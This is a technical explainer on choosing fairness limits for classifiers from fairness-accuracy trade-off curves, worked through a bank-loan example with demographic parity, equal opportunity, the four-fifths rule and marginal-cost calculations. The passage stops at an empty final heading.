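# Choosing a Fairness Requirement for a Particular Dataset from Its Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Curve

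## How unfairness is measured and limits are set

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past records, that puts each case into one of two classes, such as loan applications to approve and those to refuse. It can treat one group of people worse than another, even if nobody intended it to. A fairness requirement limits that difference in treatment. Whoever sets the requirement has to choose a way to measure the difference and a maximum value for that measure.

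The main difficulty is choosing how large a difference between groups to allow. Shrinking the difference often makes a classifier less accurate, and the loss can be much bigger on one dataset than on another. For this reason, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) argued in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* against using the same limit everywhere. They proposed estimating the smallest difference achievable at each level of accuracy on the dataset at hand, and using that curve to choose the limit. The measures of unfairness are simple enough to calculate by hand for a small bank.

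### A bank and its applicants

The bank knows each applicant's features, X, such as income and the size of the loan. Each applicant also has a sensitive attribute, A, such as gender or race, which here is either group 1 or group 2. The true label, Y, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. The bank doesn't know Y when it decides, so it needs a classifier, h, which takes the features and returns a decision, h(X), of 1 to approve or 0 to refuse. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses the same example and coding.

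Suppose 200 people apply for loans and all the true labels eventually become known. This is unrealistic, since a bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 63 | 40 |
| Would default | 30 | 50 |
| Would default, and the bank approves | 9 | 5 |
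| All approvals | 72 | 45 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the true label. The bank correctly approves 63 + 40 people and correctly refuses 21 + 45, so 169 of its 200 decisions are correct, an accuracy of 84.5%.

### Three ways to measure the gap

The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions:

|P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 2)| = |0.72 − 0.45| = 0.27

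This measure ignores the true label altogether. The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label is positive, which here means people who would repay. The bank approves 63 of 70 in group 1 and 40 of 50 in group 2:

|P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 2, Y = 1)| = |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.10

Equalized odds is a stricter condition. It demands equal approval rates among people who would repay and also among people who would default. The approval rate among defaulters, the false positive rate, is 9 of 30 in group 1 and 5 of 50 in group 2, a difference of 0.20. To get a single number out of the two differences, a common convention is to take the larger:

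max over y = 0, 1 of |P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 2, Y = y)| = max(0.20, 0.10) = 0.20

Another convention is to average them, which would give 0.15. A classifier's fairness violation is its value on whichever measure is used, and it ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means no difference.

So the same 200 decisions have a violation of 0.27, 0.10 or 0.20, depending on the measure. With a cap of 0.10, the bank just complies on equal opportunity and fails on the other two. The measures disagree because 70% of group 1 would repay, but only 50% of group 2 would. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 0.20.

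A group's approval rate is its repayment rate times the approval rate among repayers, plus its default rate times the approval rate among defaulters. If equalized odds holds exactly, both groups have the same approval rate t for repayers and the same approval rate f for defaulters. With repayment rates of 70% and 50%, the groups' overall approval rates are 0.7t + 0.3f and 0.5t + 0.5f, which differ by 0.2(t − f). This difference is zero only when t = f, which means the bank approves defaulters as often as repayers and the classifier is useless. Wilms and Heitz point out that most fairness criteria can't hold at the same time, so someone has to choose among them. They regard that choice as philosophical as well as mathematical.

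There are smaller choices hiding in the definitions too. In the loan example of Taufiq and colleagues, the label records whether a person defaults, so the "positive" cases are the defaulters. Code the table that way and the equal opportunity gap compares how often the bank correctly refuses defaulters, 70% in group 1 against 90% in group 2. The gap doubles to 0.20 although not a single decision has changed. (The demographic parity gap stays at 0.27 either way.)

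Wilms and Heitz object more fundamentally that these measures count decisions, while people care about how those decisions affect them. They give the example of a medical treatment with severe side effects, which helps a patient who has the disease but harms one who doesn't. A loan may also harm a borrower who can't repay it, yet the demographic parity gap counts it as a benefit like any other approval. Wilms and Heitz replace the count with a table of how much each decision is worth to each kind of person, and show that the usual measures are special cases.

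### Fixed standards

A fairness requirement of 0 means exact parity. In practice people tolerate some disparity, and very often they apply a fixed standard, with the same limit for every dataset. Taufiq and colleagues give "below 10%" as their example of a uniform requirement. The online demonstration of AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, treats a difference in approval rates between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair. Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, sets a default limit of 0.01 during training on the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. The two limits apply to slightly different quantities, but the tenfold gap between them suggests that neither has a deep justification.

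The best-known fixed standard comes from American employment law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed job discrimination, several federal agencies issued conflicting advice on hiring tests. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the Guidelines, agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group (EEOC, 2024). A rate below four-fifths of the highest generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and a rate above four-fifths generally doesn't. An employer whose test had an adverse impact had to show that the test was valid for the job. Because this was technical and expensive, employers had a strong incentive to keep every group's rate above the four-fifths threshold.

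The bank's ratio is 0.45/0.72, or about 0.63, well under 0.8. (The Guidelines cover hiring and promotion, so applying them to loans is only an analogy.) But the four-fifths rule limits a ratio, while the measures above are differences, and the two can easily disagree:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Ratio | Difference | Four-fifths rule | Difference of at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 0.83 | 0.15 | meets | fails |
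| 72% | 45% | 0.63 | 0.27 | fails | fails |
| 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.05 | meets | meets |
| 5% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.03 | fails | meets |

If the higher rate is p, the four-fifths rule allows a difference of up to 0.2p, which equals 0.10 when p is 0.5. The rule is therefore looser than a fixed limit of 0.10 when p is above 0.5, and stricter when p is below 0.5. For example, if an employer hires 5% of applicants from the group with the higher rate, the rule requires it to hire at least 4% from the other. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. In the table's first row, the two groups' approval rates satisfy the four-fifths rule, but their refusal rates are 10% and 25%, so one group is refused 2.5 times as often. The difference is 0.15 for both approvals and refusals.

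A ratio also does not reflect sample size. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex. The other had ten of each, and hired three men and two women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have had an adverse impact against men. Even at the larger firm, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, according to the standard test for comparing two proportions. At the same hiring rates, a firm would need roughly 145 applicants of each sex for the gap to reach the usual 5% threshold.

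The agencies knew this, and the EEOC text has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still be an adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count as one if the numbers are small, or if a recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual.

### What the four-fifths rule is worth in late 2026

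The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though computer scientists often treat it as one. Raghavan and Kim, writing before the recent federal changes, describe how courts handle a "disparate impact" case, which concerns unequal effects and requires no proof of intent. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same purpose with less disparity. A ratio below four-fifths doesn't always get a plaintiff past the first step, and a ratio above it doesn't protect the employer. Courts rely more on tests of statistical significance. The EEOC also could not have made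 the rule binding by itself. Its power to issue legislative regulations under Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act, covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, according to its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026).

The rule did have the backing of federal enforcers, but most of that is gone. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, on the ground that they pushed employers toward racial discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to the law firm NT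 Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

The EEOC plans to go further and rescind its interpretive guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported a projected final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, so the text would remain in place until then. By October the proposal had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A second copy of the guidelines is in Title 41 of the federal code, where the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) still showed it in mid-June, and the EEOC's plan wouldn't affect how other agencies apply them.

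Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them, as the National Law Review stresses. Some states and cities are also adding requirements, such as bias audits of automated hiring tools. Less discriminatory alternatives may matter more than before because, in the Justice Department's view, a plaintiff must always identify another approach that would work equally well for the employer with less unequal results. As of late 2026, the main federal sponsor of the four-fifths rule of thumb is trying to withdraw it, and an employer who meets the ratio can still lose in court.

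### Four datasets

Research on fairness limits keeps returning to a few public datasets, and Taufiq and colleagues use four of them:

- Adult holds US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year; Taufiq and colleagues compare men and women.
- COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend, usually with race as the sensitive attribute.
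- CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels for features such as hair color or a smile.
- Jigsaw is a collection of online comments that human raters marked as toxic or not.

One number is unlikely to suit all four. If a regulator capped the demographic parity gap at 0.10, a bank whose two groups repay equally often could comply with a perfect classifier. For the bank in the table, approving exactly the people who would repay leaves a gap of 0.20, so reducing it to 0.10 would require at least ten wrong decisions out of 200, however good the bank's predictions. Those errors may be worth accepting, and perhaps the limit should be even tighter. But the agencies that settled on four-fifths in 1978 and the programmers who chose 0.01 as a default knew nothing about this bank's applicants.

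## The smallest unfairness achievable at each accuracy

Before the bank can choose a limit of its own, it needs to know which limits it could meet and how accurate it could still be. Taufiq and colleagues turn this into an optimization problem. Let H be the model class, the set of classifiers from which the bank may choose, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Write acc(h) for a classifier's accuracy and Φ(h) for its fairness violation on whichever measure the bank has picked. An accuracy floor, ψ, is the lowest accuracy the bank will accept. The trade-off curve is the smallest violation achievable at each floor:

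τ*(ψ) = min over h in H of Φ(h), subject to acc(h) ≥ ψ

Accuracy and violation are measured here over the whole population the data come from. The bank has only a sample, so it can only estimate the curve. If no classifier in H has accuracy of at least ψ, Taufiq and colleagues set τ*(ψ) to 1, the worst possible value.

The curve never falls as ψ rises. Every classifier that is at least 80% accurate is also at least 75% accurate, so raising the floor from 75% to 80% can only remove candidates. The smallest violation among those that remain can't be lower than before.

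The curve is usually zero at low accuracy floors. The bank can always approve everybody, which makes the demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps all zero. Since 120 of its 200 applicants would repay, approving everybody is 60% accurate, so τ*(ψ) is 0 for any floor up to 60%. The hard choices are at floors between 60% and the highest accuracy in the class.

On a graph with accuracy along the bottom and violation up the side, each classifier is a point. If the point lies above the curve, some other classifier in H is at least as accurate and has a smaller violation. The vertical distance is the suboptimality gap:

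Δ(h) = Φ(h) − τ*(acc(h))

Poor training alone can make a model more unfair than it needs to be at a given accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues trained one model on COMPAS for up to 1,000 passes through the data and another with the same design for 20. The second model had larger fairness violations at the same accuracy.

By definition, no classifier in H can lie below the curve. If one seems to, either the test sample made it look fairer or more accurate than it is, the estimate of the curve is too high, or the classifier isn't in H.

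### Two populations

How much accuracy the bank loses under a limit of 0.10 depends on the population. Two invented populations show how much the loss can vary. Each has two groups of equal size, and the bank knows each applicant's probability of repaying given their features, p = P(Y = 1 | x).

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in group 1 | evenly spread from 0.2 to 1 | evenly spread from 0.4 to 1 |
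| Probabilities in group 2 | evenly spread from 0 to 0.8 | evenly spread from 0 to 0.6 |
| Approval rates with a cut-off of 0.5 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 83.3% and 16.7% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 71.25% | 71.67% |

With no fairness requirement, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose probability is at least 0.5. In group 1 of Population 1, it refuses the 37.5% of people with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5, and is correct for 65% of them on average. It approves the other 62.5%, whose probabilities run from 0.5 to 1, and is correct for 75% of them on average. Its accuracy in group 1 is therefore 0.375 × 0.65 + 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.7125. Group 2 is the mirror image and has the same accuracy.

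To shrink the gap, the bank has to refuse more people in group 1 or approve more in group 2. Refusing someone it would have approved lowers its chance of being right from p to 1 − p, a loss of 2p − 1. The loss is 0.02 when p is 0.51 and 0.8 when p is 0.9, so the bank should start with borderline cases.

Suppose it raises group 1's cut-off to 0.5 + s and lowers group 2's to 0.5 − s. Let w be the width of each group's range, 0.8 in Population 1 and 0.6 in Population 2. Then:

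1. A share s/w of each group gets a different decision. One approval rate falls by s/w and the other rises by s/w, so the gap shrinks by g = 2s/w.
2. The loss per changed decision runs evenly from 0 to 2s and averages s, so accuracy falls by s × s/w = s²/w.
3. Since s = gw/2, the loss of accuracy is wg²/4. This is 0.2g² in Population 1 and 0.15g² in Population 2.

To meet a limit of 0.10, Population 1's gap has to fall by 0.15. The cut-offs move to 0.56 and 0.44, and accuracy falls by 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points. Population 2's gap has to fall by 0.567, which moves its cut-offs to 0.67 and 0.33 and lowers accuracy by 4.8 points. The same limit therefore reduces one bank's accuracy by more than ten times as much as the other's, although they started out almost equally accurate. Population 2 would lose less accuracy than Population 1 for a cut of the same size, but its gap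 has to fall much further.

Solving for the gap gives the curves. For Population 1, τ*(ψ) = 0.25 − √((0.7125 − ψ)/0.2) when ψ is between 0.70 and 0.7125. For Population 2, τ*(ψ) = 0.667 − √((0.7167 − ψ)/0.15) when ψ is between 0.65 and 0.7167.

| Accuracy floor ψ | τ*(ψ), Population 1 | τ*(ψ), Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 68% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 71% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
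| 71.5% | 1 (out of reach) | 0.56 |

A bank that requires 70% accuracy can achieve exact parity in Population 1, but in Population 2 it can't get the gap below a third. The table can also be used to judge individual classifiers. A classifier with a gap of 0.20 at 71% accuracy would have a suboptimality gap of 0.06 in Population 1 and would be impossible in Population 2.

Real datasets differ in the same way. In experiments by Taufiq and colleagues, a near-zero violation seemed much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS. The smallest demographic parity gap rose gradually with accuracy on Adult and COMPAS, but on CelebA it rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%.

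### Why cut-offs are the best rules

The calculation assumed that the bank can't do better than a cut-off for each group. To see why, suppose it refuses someone in group 1 whose probability is 0.8 and approves someone else in group 1 whose probability is 0.6. If it swaps the two decisions, group 1's approval rate stays the same, and so does the gap, but the expected number of correct decisions on these two people rises from 0.8 to 1.2. The original rule therefore wasn't on the curve. The bank can keep making such swaps until everyone it approves in a group has a higher probability than everyone it refuses in that group, which makes its rule a cut-off for each group. Since the swaps happen within a group, the two cut-offs don't have to match.

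Earlier theorems, from 2016 and 2017, covered exact parity on a few standard measures. Wilms and Heitz extend the result to a much wider family of measures and to partial fairness, so it covers the whole curve. They first prove that, among all rules that give one group the same average benefit, the best for the decision maker is a single cut-off on the probability of a positive label. They then apply this to every group. If a rule isn't a cut-off in some group, the decision maker can do better by switching to a cut-off there that keeps the group's average benefit the same. The theorem handles one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds, which constrains two rates at once.

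The theorem doesn't say how far apart the cut-offs should be. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give formulas for this, drawing on earlier proofs. For demographic parity, the cut-offs are

1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for the group with the higher approval rate, and 1/2 − λ/(2π₂) for the other,

where π₁ and π₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and λ is a number that starts at zero and grows as the limit tightens. With equal groups the two shifts are equal and opposite, as in Populations 1 and 2. If one group makes up only 20% of the population, its cut-off moves four times as far as the other group's, because each decision has four times the effect on its approval rate.

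For equal opportunity, the cut-offs are 1/(2 − λ/π₁₁) for the favored group and 1/(2 + λ/π₁₂) for the other group, where π₁₁ and π₁₂ are the shares of the whole population that belong to each group and have a positive label. The formulas differ because approving someone raises the approval rate among repayers only if that person would repay, which happens with probability p. So the same classifier can need a different adjustment for each measure of unfairness, and it has a different curve for each.

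### When the best rule prefers the less likely

Decision rules usually approve people above a cut-off, but Wilms and Heitz show that for some fairness measures the best rule approves the people below it, which is called an upper cut-off. An upper cut-off is never best under demographic parity, which counts every approval as equally good for the person who gets it. It can be best when approval helps some people and harms others, so that the expected benefit of approval changes sign at some probability between 0 and 1. Earlier work had also found upper cut-offs for measures calculated among people who received the same decision, such as the share of approved borrowers who repay.

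The example is the treatment with severe side effects. It is worth 1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who doesn't. If a patient has the disease with probability p, the expected benefit is 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 0.5. The decision maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses only 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so it prefers to treat everyone whose p is above 0.33. The fairness violation is the difference between the two groups' average benefits.

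Wilms and Heitz tried about four million combinations of cut-offs on two synthetic groups. When the permitted violation was above 0.18, the best rules treated the patients more likely to be sick in both groups. As the limit tightened, these rules lowered the better-off group's cut-off to zero, because treating healthy people harms them and pulls that group's average down toward the other's. Once everyone in that group was treated, tightening the limit further meant withholding treatment from the members most likely to be sick. At a violation of zero, this left the decision maker considerably better off than any rule with ordinary cut-offs in both groups.

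Nobody would defend that policy to a patient, but it is on the frontier because the frontier depends only on the decision maker's gain and the difference between two averages. Critics of fairness optimization call this kind of result cherry-picking.

### How the model class changes the curve

Separate cut-offs require the bank to treat two people with the same probability differently because of their group. Wilms and Heitz note that the law may prohibit this. Suppose the bank in Population 1 must use one cut-off for everybody.

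Moving a common cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 leaves the gap at 0.25, because both groups gain or lose approvals at the same rate. Raising the cut-off shrinks the gap only above 0.8, where no one in group 2 is approved. There the gap is (1 − c)/0.8 for a cut-off of c, and it reaches 0.10 at c = 0.92. At that cut-off the bank refuses all of group 2 and 90% of group 1, and its accuracy is 54.6%, compared with 50% for refusing everyone. A cut-off of 0.08 gives the same gap and accuracy by approving almost everyone.

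As a third option, the bank can let the decision depend on the probability in any way, but not on the group.

| Rules in H | Best rule with a gap of 0.10 in Population 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cut-off for each group | approve above 0.56 in group 1 and above 0.44 in group 2 | 70.8% |
| Any rule based on the probability alone | approve from 0.14 to 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.8, and above 0.86 | 66.3% |
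| One common cut-off | approve above 0.92 (or above 0.08) | 54.6% |

The middle rule turns down applicants with an 83% chance of repaying and accepts others with a 17% chance because these probabilities reveal which group the applicants belong to. Only members of group 1 have probabilities above 0.8, and only members of group 2 have probabilities below 0.2. In effect, the rule has a cut-off of 0.86 for people who must belong to group 1, 0.14 for people who must belong to group 2, and 0.5 for everyone else. This is as close to group-specific cut-offs as a rule can get without using the sensitive attribute.

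Wilms and Heitz found something similar on Adult. They compared their own frontier, built from separate cut-offs for men and women, with one from a training method by Liu and Vicente that doesn't use sex in its decisions. At a demographic parity gap of 0.05, the method's classifier still applied roughly the cut-offs that the theorem predicts, lower for one sex than for the other, though the cut-offs were not sharp. Other features had evidently served as proxies for sex. Wilms and Heitz call this observation anecdotal but expect it to hold for other methods too.

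A claim about the smallest achievable violation means little unless it specifies which rules are allowed. In Population 1, meeting the limit of 0.10 lowers accuracy by 0.45 points with separate cut-offs and by 16.65 points with a common one. A bank that cites the second figure and a regulator that cites the first may both have calculated correctly.

### The limit over all rules, and what training methods reach

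If H contains every possible rule based on the same features, the curve is the outer limit, which no training method can beat. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to divide unfairness into two parts. *Aleatoric* discrimination is inherent in the data and would remain even if a developer knew the population perfectly and had unlimited computing power. *Epistemic* discrimination comes from the developer's choices, such as an ill-suited model class or a poor training method. The paper draws the limit with the axes exchanged, as the highest accuracy possible at each level of fairness violation, and measures epistemic discrimination by how far a classifier's accuracy falls below that limit.

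In Population 1, for example, a bank that uses a common cut-off of 0.5 can reduce its gap from 0.25 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy by adopting separate cut-offs. Almost all the accuracy it would lose by raising the common cut-off to 0.92 instead is therefore due to its model class. But without better features, no model with a gap of 0.10 can be more than 70.8% accurate.

The distinction also suggests different remedies. Wang and colleagues argue that if one group's records have many missing values, collecting data will help more than choosing a more complex model. In their experiments, the aleatoric part increased and fairness methods became much less effective when missing values affected the groups unequally. If the model class can't represent one group's pattern, more data on that group won't remove the disparity.

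A training method reaches only some of the points that its model class allows, so its results set only a lower bound on the best accuracy at each gap. If a method reaches 70% accuracy with a gap of 0.10, the best accuracy at that gap is at least 70% and might be much higher. On Adult, for example, Liu and Vicente's method was less accurate than the separate cut-offs even at the most accurate point, where the best rule uses a cut-off of 0.5 for both sexes and knowing an applicant's sex doesn't help. Wilms and Heitz conclude that the method itself caused this part of the shortfall.

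To find out how much existing methods could still improve, we need an upper estimate of the best achievable accuracy. Wang and colleagues devised an algorithm that starts with an overly optimistic estimate and lowers it step by step, ruling out combinations of error rates that no classifier could produce from the features. The true limit lies between this estimate and the results of actual methods. On Adult and COMPAS, with equalized odds as the measure, two leading fairness methods came close to the estimate, so both the estimate and the methods must be close to the true limit.

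This result is encouraging, but the test conditions were favorable. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same full dataset to remove sampling error, and they started both methods from a classifier that was already close to the most accurate possible. A bank that trains on a few thousand past customers and lends to new ones should expect worse results. Wang and colleagues also describe these tabular datasets as overused and see little to gain from testing more methods on them.

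Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, found that most of the image models they tested were far from the estimated limit. They evaluated about 900 ordinary supervised models and 100 models that classify images without training on the specific task. On CelebA, the task was to recognize high cheekbones, with gender and age as the sensitive attributes. The results suggest that off-the-shelf models often have a lot of avoidable disparity, which is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who tested methods built specifically to reduce unfairness.

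### Limits that ignore the features

Dehdashtian and colleagues also estimate a looser limit that depends only on the true labels and the groups. It applies to an imaginary classifier that is given the true labels. They call the region between the two limits "possible with extra data" because better features could move a classifier into it. No data could move a classifier past the looser limit.

For Populations 1 and 2, the looser limit follows from the repayment rates alone, as it did for the bank's 200 applicants. The rates are 60% and 40% in Population 1, so a demographic parity gap of 0.10 allows an accuracy of at most 95%. In Population 2 they are 70% and 30%, which allows at most 85%. The features allow only 70.8% and 66.9%. The looser limit also overstates the accuracy lost by meeting the fairness requirement, giving 5 and 15 points instead of 0.45 and 4.8. It assumes a classifier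 that is given the true outcomes and so has no borderline cases, which means every decision changed to narrow the gap becomes an error.

Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, proposed a frontier of this kind. It starts from eight numbers, the counts of correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct refusals and wrong refusals in each group. For the bank these are 63, 9, 21 and 7 in group 1, and 40, 5, 45 and 10 in group 2. Most measures of group fairness are simple functions of these numbers. Kim and colleagues treat the numbers as unknowns and search for the combination that minimizes a weighted sum of squared error and squared unfairness. The combination must match the known totals, such as the 70 people in group 1 who would repay. The search doesn't need a model, so an engineer can use it to compare how demanding different fairness conditions are before training anything. A second version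 adds constraints from an already trained classifier.

Many combinations have the right totals, but no real classifier can achieve them. Wang and colleagues give an extreme case in which the features contain no information about either the label or the group. Every classifier must then approve people at the same rate whatever their label or group, yet the totals still permit a perfect classifier. When they ran their algorithm on real data with only the constraints that *FACT* uses, it estimated the best accuracy at close to 100% for every equalized odds limit. This follows from the definition of equalized odds, because a perfect classifier has a gap of zero.

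Taufiq and colleagues tested both versions of the *FACT* frontier on Adult. None of the fairness methods they tried reached either one, and they judged the version without a model completely uninformative. The methods might all have been poor, but Wang and colleagues found methods that came close to a limit that accounts for the features on the same dataset, so it is more likely that the *FACT* frontier is unreachable. An auditor who used it as the benchmark would fail nearly every lender.

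### The frontier of two groups' error rates

In *Algorithm Design*, the economists Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead plot one group's error rate on each axis, so overall accuracy doesn't appear. One outcome beats another if neither group's error is higher, the difference between the errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. Their frontier consists of the achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome beats.

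The curve's shape depends on whether the inputs are *group-skewed*, which roughly means that they predict better for the same group whichever group the designer favors. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the algorithm sees only a high or low score. Following the score gives an error rate of 1/4 in one group and 1/3 in the other, and no rule does better for either. The only way to narrow the gap is to rely less on the score, which raises both error rates until they are equal at 50%. Some people would accept that trade-off. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of participants chose more equal shares even though everyone got less.

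If the algorithm also had group membership as an input, it could equalize the errors by making more mistakes only in the better-off group. Without group skew, raising both groups' errors is never worthwhile, however much the designer cares about fairness. The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), states that reducing accuracy for both groups is justified "if and only if inputs are group skewed".

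This frontier can't replace a trade-off curve based on approval rates. In Population 1, a cut-off of 0.5 gives both groups the same error rate, 28.75%, which is the lowest possible for each. The frontier is therefore a single point, with no trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. The same is true of Population 2, where both error rates are 28.33%, even though the bank approves 83% of one group and 17% of the other.

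## What each further unit of fairness costs

In Population 1, the invented example with a starting gap of 0.25, reaching exact parity lowers the bank's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. This is the total cost of the requirement. The average cost is 0.05 points for every 0.01 taken off the gap. Suppose the bank has already reduced its gap to 0.10 and is deciding whether to go to 0.09. The total and average costs both include reductions it has already made, so it needs the marginal cost of fairness, which is the accuracy lost for one further small reduction from its current gap.

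If L(v) is the total accuracy lost by keeping the gap at or below v, the marginal cost is the slope −L′(v). For Population 1:

L(v) = 0.2(0.25 − v)², so −L′(v) = 0.4(0.25 − v)

The marginal loss of accuracy is zero at the starting gap, 0.06 at a gap of 0.10, and 0.10 at exact parity. At a gap of 0.10, then, taking off another 0.01 lowers accuracy by about 0.06 percentage points. At exact parity the marginal loss is twice the average, so a bank that used the average to estimate the accuracy lost in its last step would underestimate it by half.

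The trade-off curve has accuracy on the horizontal axis and the violation on the vertical axis, so its slope is the drop in the violation per unit of accuracy lost. A small loss of accuracy goes with a large drop in the violation where the curve is steep, but only a small drop where it is nearly flat.

### Why the first reductions are cheap

The table splits the move to parity in Population 1 into five equal steps. In each step, the bank refuses some group 1 applicants it would have approved and approves the same number of group 2 applicants it would have refused.

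| Gap | Newly refused in group 1 | Newly approved in group 2 | Accuracy lost in this step | Total lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.20 | p from 0.50 to 0.52 | p from 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.20 to 0.15 | p from 0.52 to 0.54 | p from 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.15 points | 0.20 points |
| 0.15 to 0.10 | p from 0.54 to 0.56 | p from 0.44 to 0.46 | 0.25 points | 0.45 points |
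| 0.10 to 0.05 | p from 0.56 to 0.58 | p from 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.35 points | 0.80 points |
| 0.05 to 0 | p from 0.58 to 0.60 | p from 0.40 to 0.42 | 0.45 points | 1.25 points |

Each step changes the decision for 2.5% of each group, but the last step lowers expected accuracy nine times as much as the first. The people affected by the first step are almost equally likely to have either outcome, so each reversed decision lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.02 on average. In the last step, the average loss is 0.18.

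This analysis goes back to two papers from 2017. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) gives the general rule behind the table: each person whose decision the fairness requirement reverses adds to the total loss of accuracy in proportion to how far their probability lies from the original cut-off. The other paper, discussed below, counts crimes instead of lost accuracy.

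The total accuracy lost to a fairness requirement can differ between two datasets much more than the accuracy lost per further unit of fairness. At a limit of 0.10, the total loss is more than ten times as high in Population 2 as in Population 1, but the loss per further unit is less than three times as high (0.17 versus 0.06).

### The multiplier as a price

Many training methods minimize a weighted sum, error + λ × violation, instead of setting a limit on the violation, and the user picks the multiplier λ. If λ is 0.06, the method removes a unit of violation only if that adds at most 0.06 to the error. At the point where the method stops, λ is therefore the rate at which error rises as violation falls.

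In Population 1 this price equals the shift in the cut-offs, s. Suppose there are N applicants, half in each group, and the bank considers refusing one more member of group 1 who has probability p:

1. Group 1 has N/2 members, so its approval rate falls by 2/N, and the gap shrinks by the same amount.
2. The expected error rate rises by (2p − 1)/N.
3. The refusal lowers the weighted sum if (2p − 1)/N is less than λ × 2/N, which means p < 1/2 + λ.

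The bank therefore refuses everyone in group 1 below 1/2 + λ, and by the same reasoning it approves everyone in group 2 above 1/2 − λ. With λ = 0.06, the cut-offs are 0.56 and 0.44, and the gap is 0.10. With λ = 0.10, they are 0.60 and 0.40, and the gap is zero. Raising λ above 0.10 changes nothing, because moving the cut-offs further would open a gap in the other direction. For groups of unequal size, replacing N/2 in the first step with each group's size gives the cut-off formula of Sharma and colleagues.

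*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) calls this number the "shadow price", a term from economics, and warns that it holds only close to the current solution. At a gap of 0.10 in Population 1, a shadow price of 0.06 points per 0.01 of gap implies that tightening the limit to 0.05 would lower accuracy by 0.30 points, but the actual loss is 0.35. For tightening to zero, the implied loss is 0.60 points and the actual loss is 0.80. If the bank instead loosens the limit to 0.15, the implied gain is 0.30 points and the actual gain is 0.25. When the marginal loss rises steadily as the limit tightens, the current shadow price always underestimates the accuracy lost by tightening and overestimates the accuracy gained by loosening.

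In a real training program, λ usually doesn't equal the accuracy lost per unit of fairness gained. Gradient-based training can't handle the jumps in an error count, so Taufiq and colleagues minimize cross-entropy, a smooth penalty that grows as the model gives the true label a lower probability. They also replace the violation with a smooth approximation. A λ of 0.1 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of wrong decisions, and its effect can differ considerably between datasets. To find how much accuracy is lost for each further unit of fairness, the practitioner has to measure the accuracy and violation of the trained models and calculate the slope between neighboring points. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest interpolating between points on their estimated curve to see how sharp the trade-off is.

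### Where the cost does not rise smoothly

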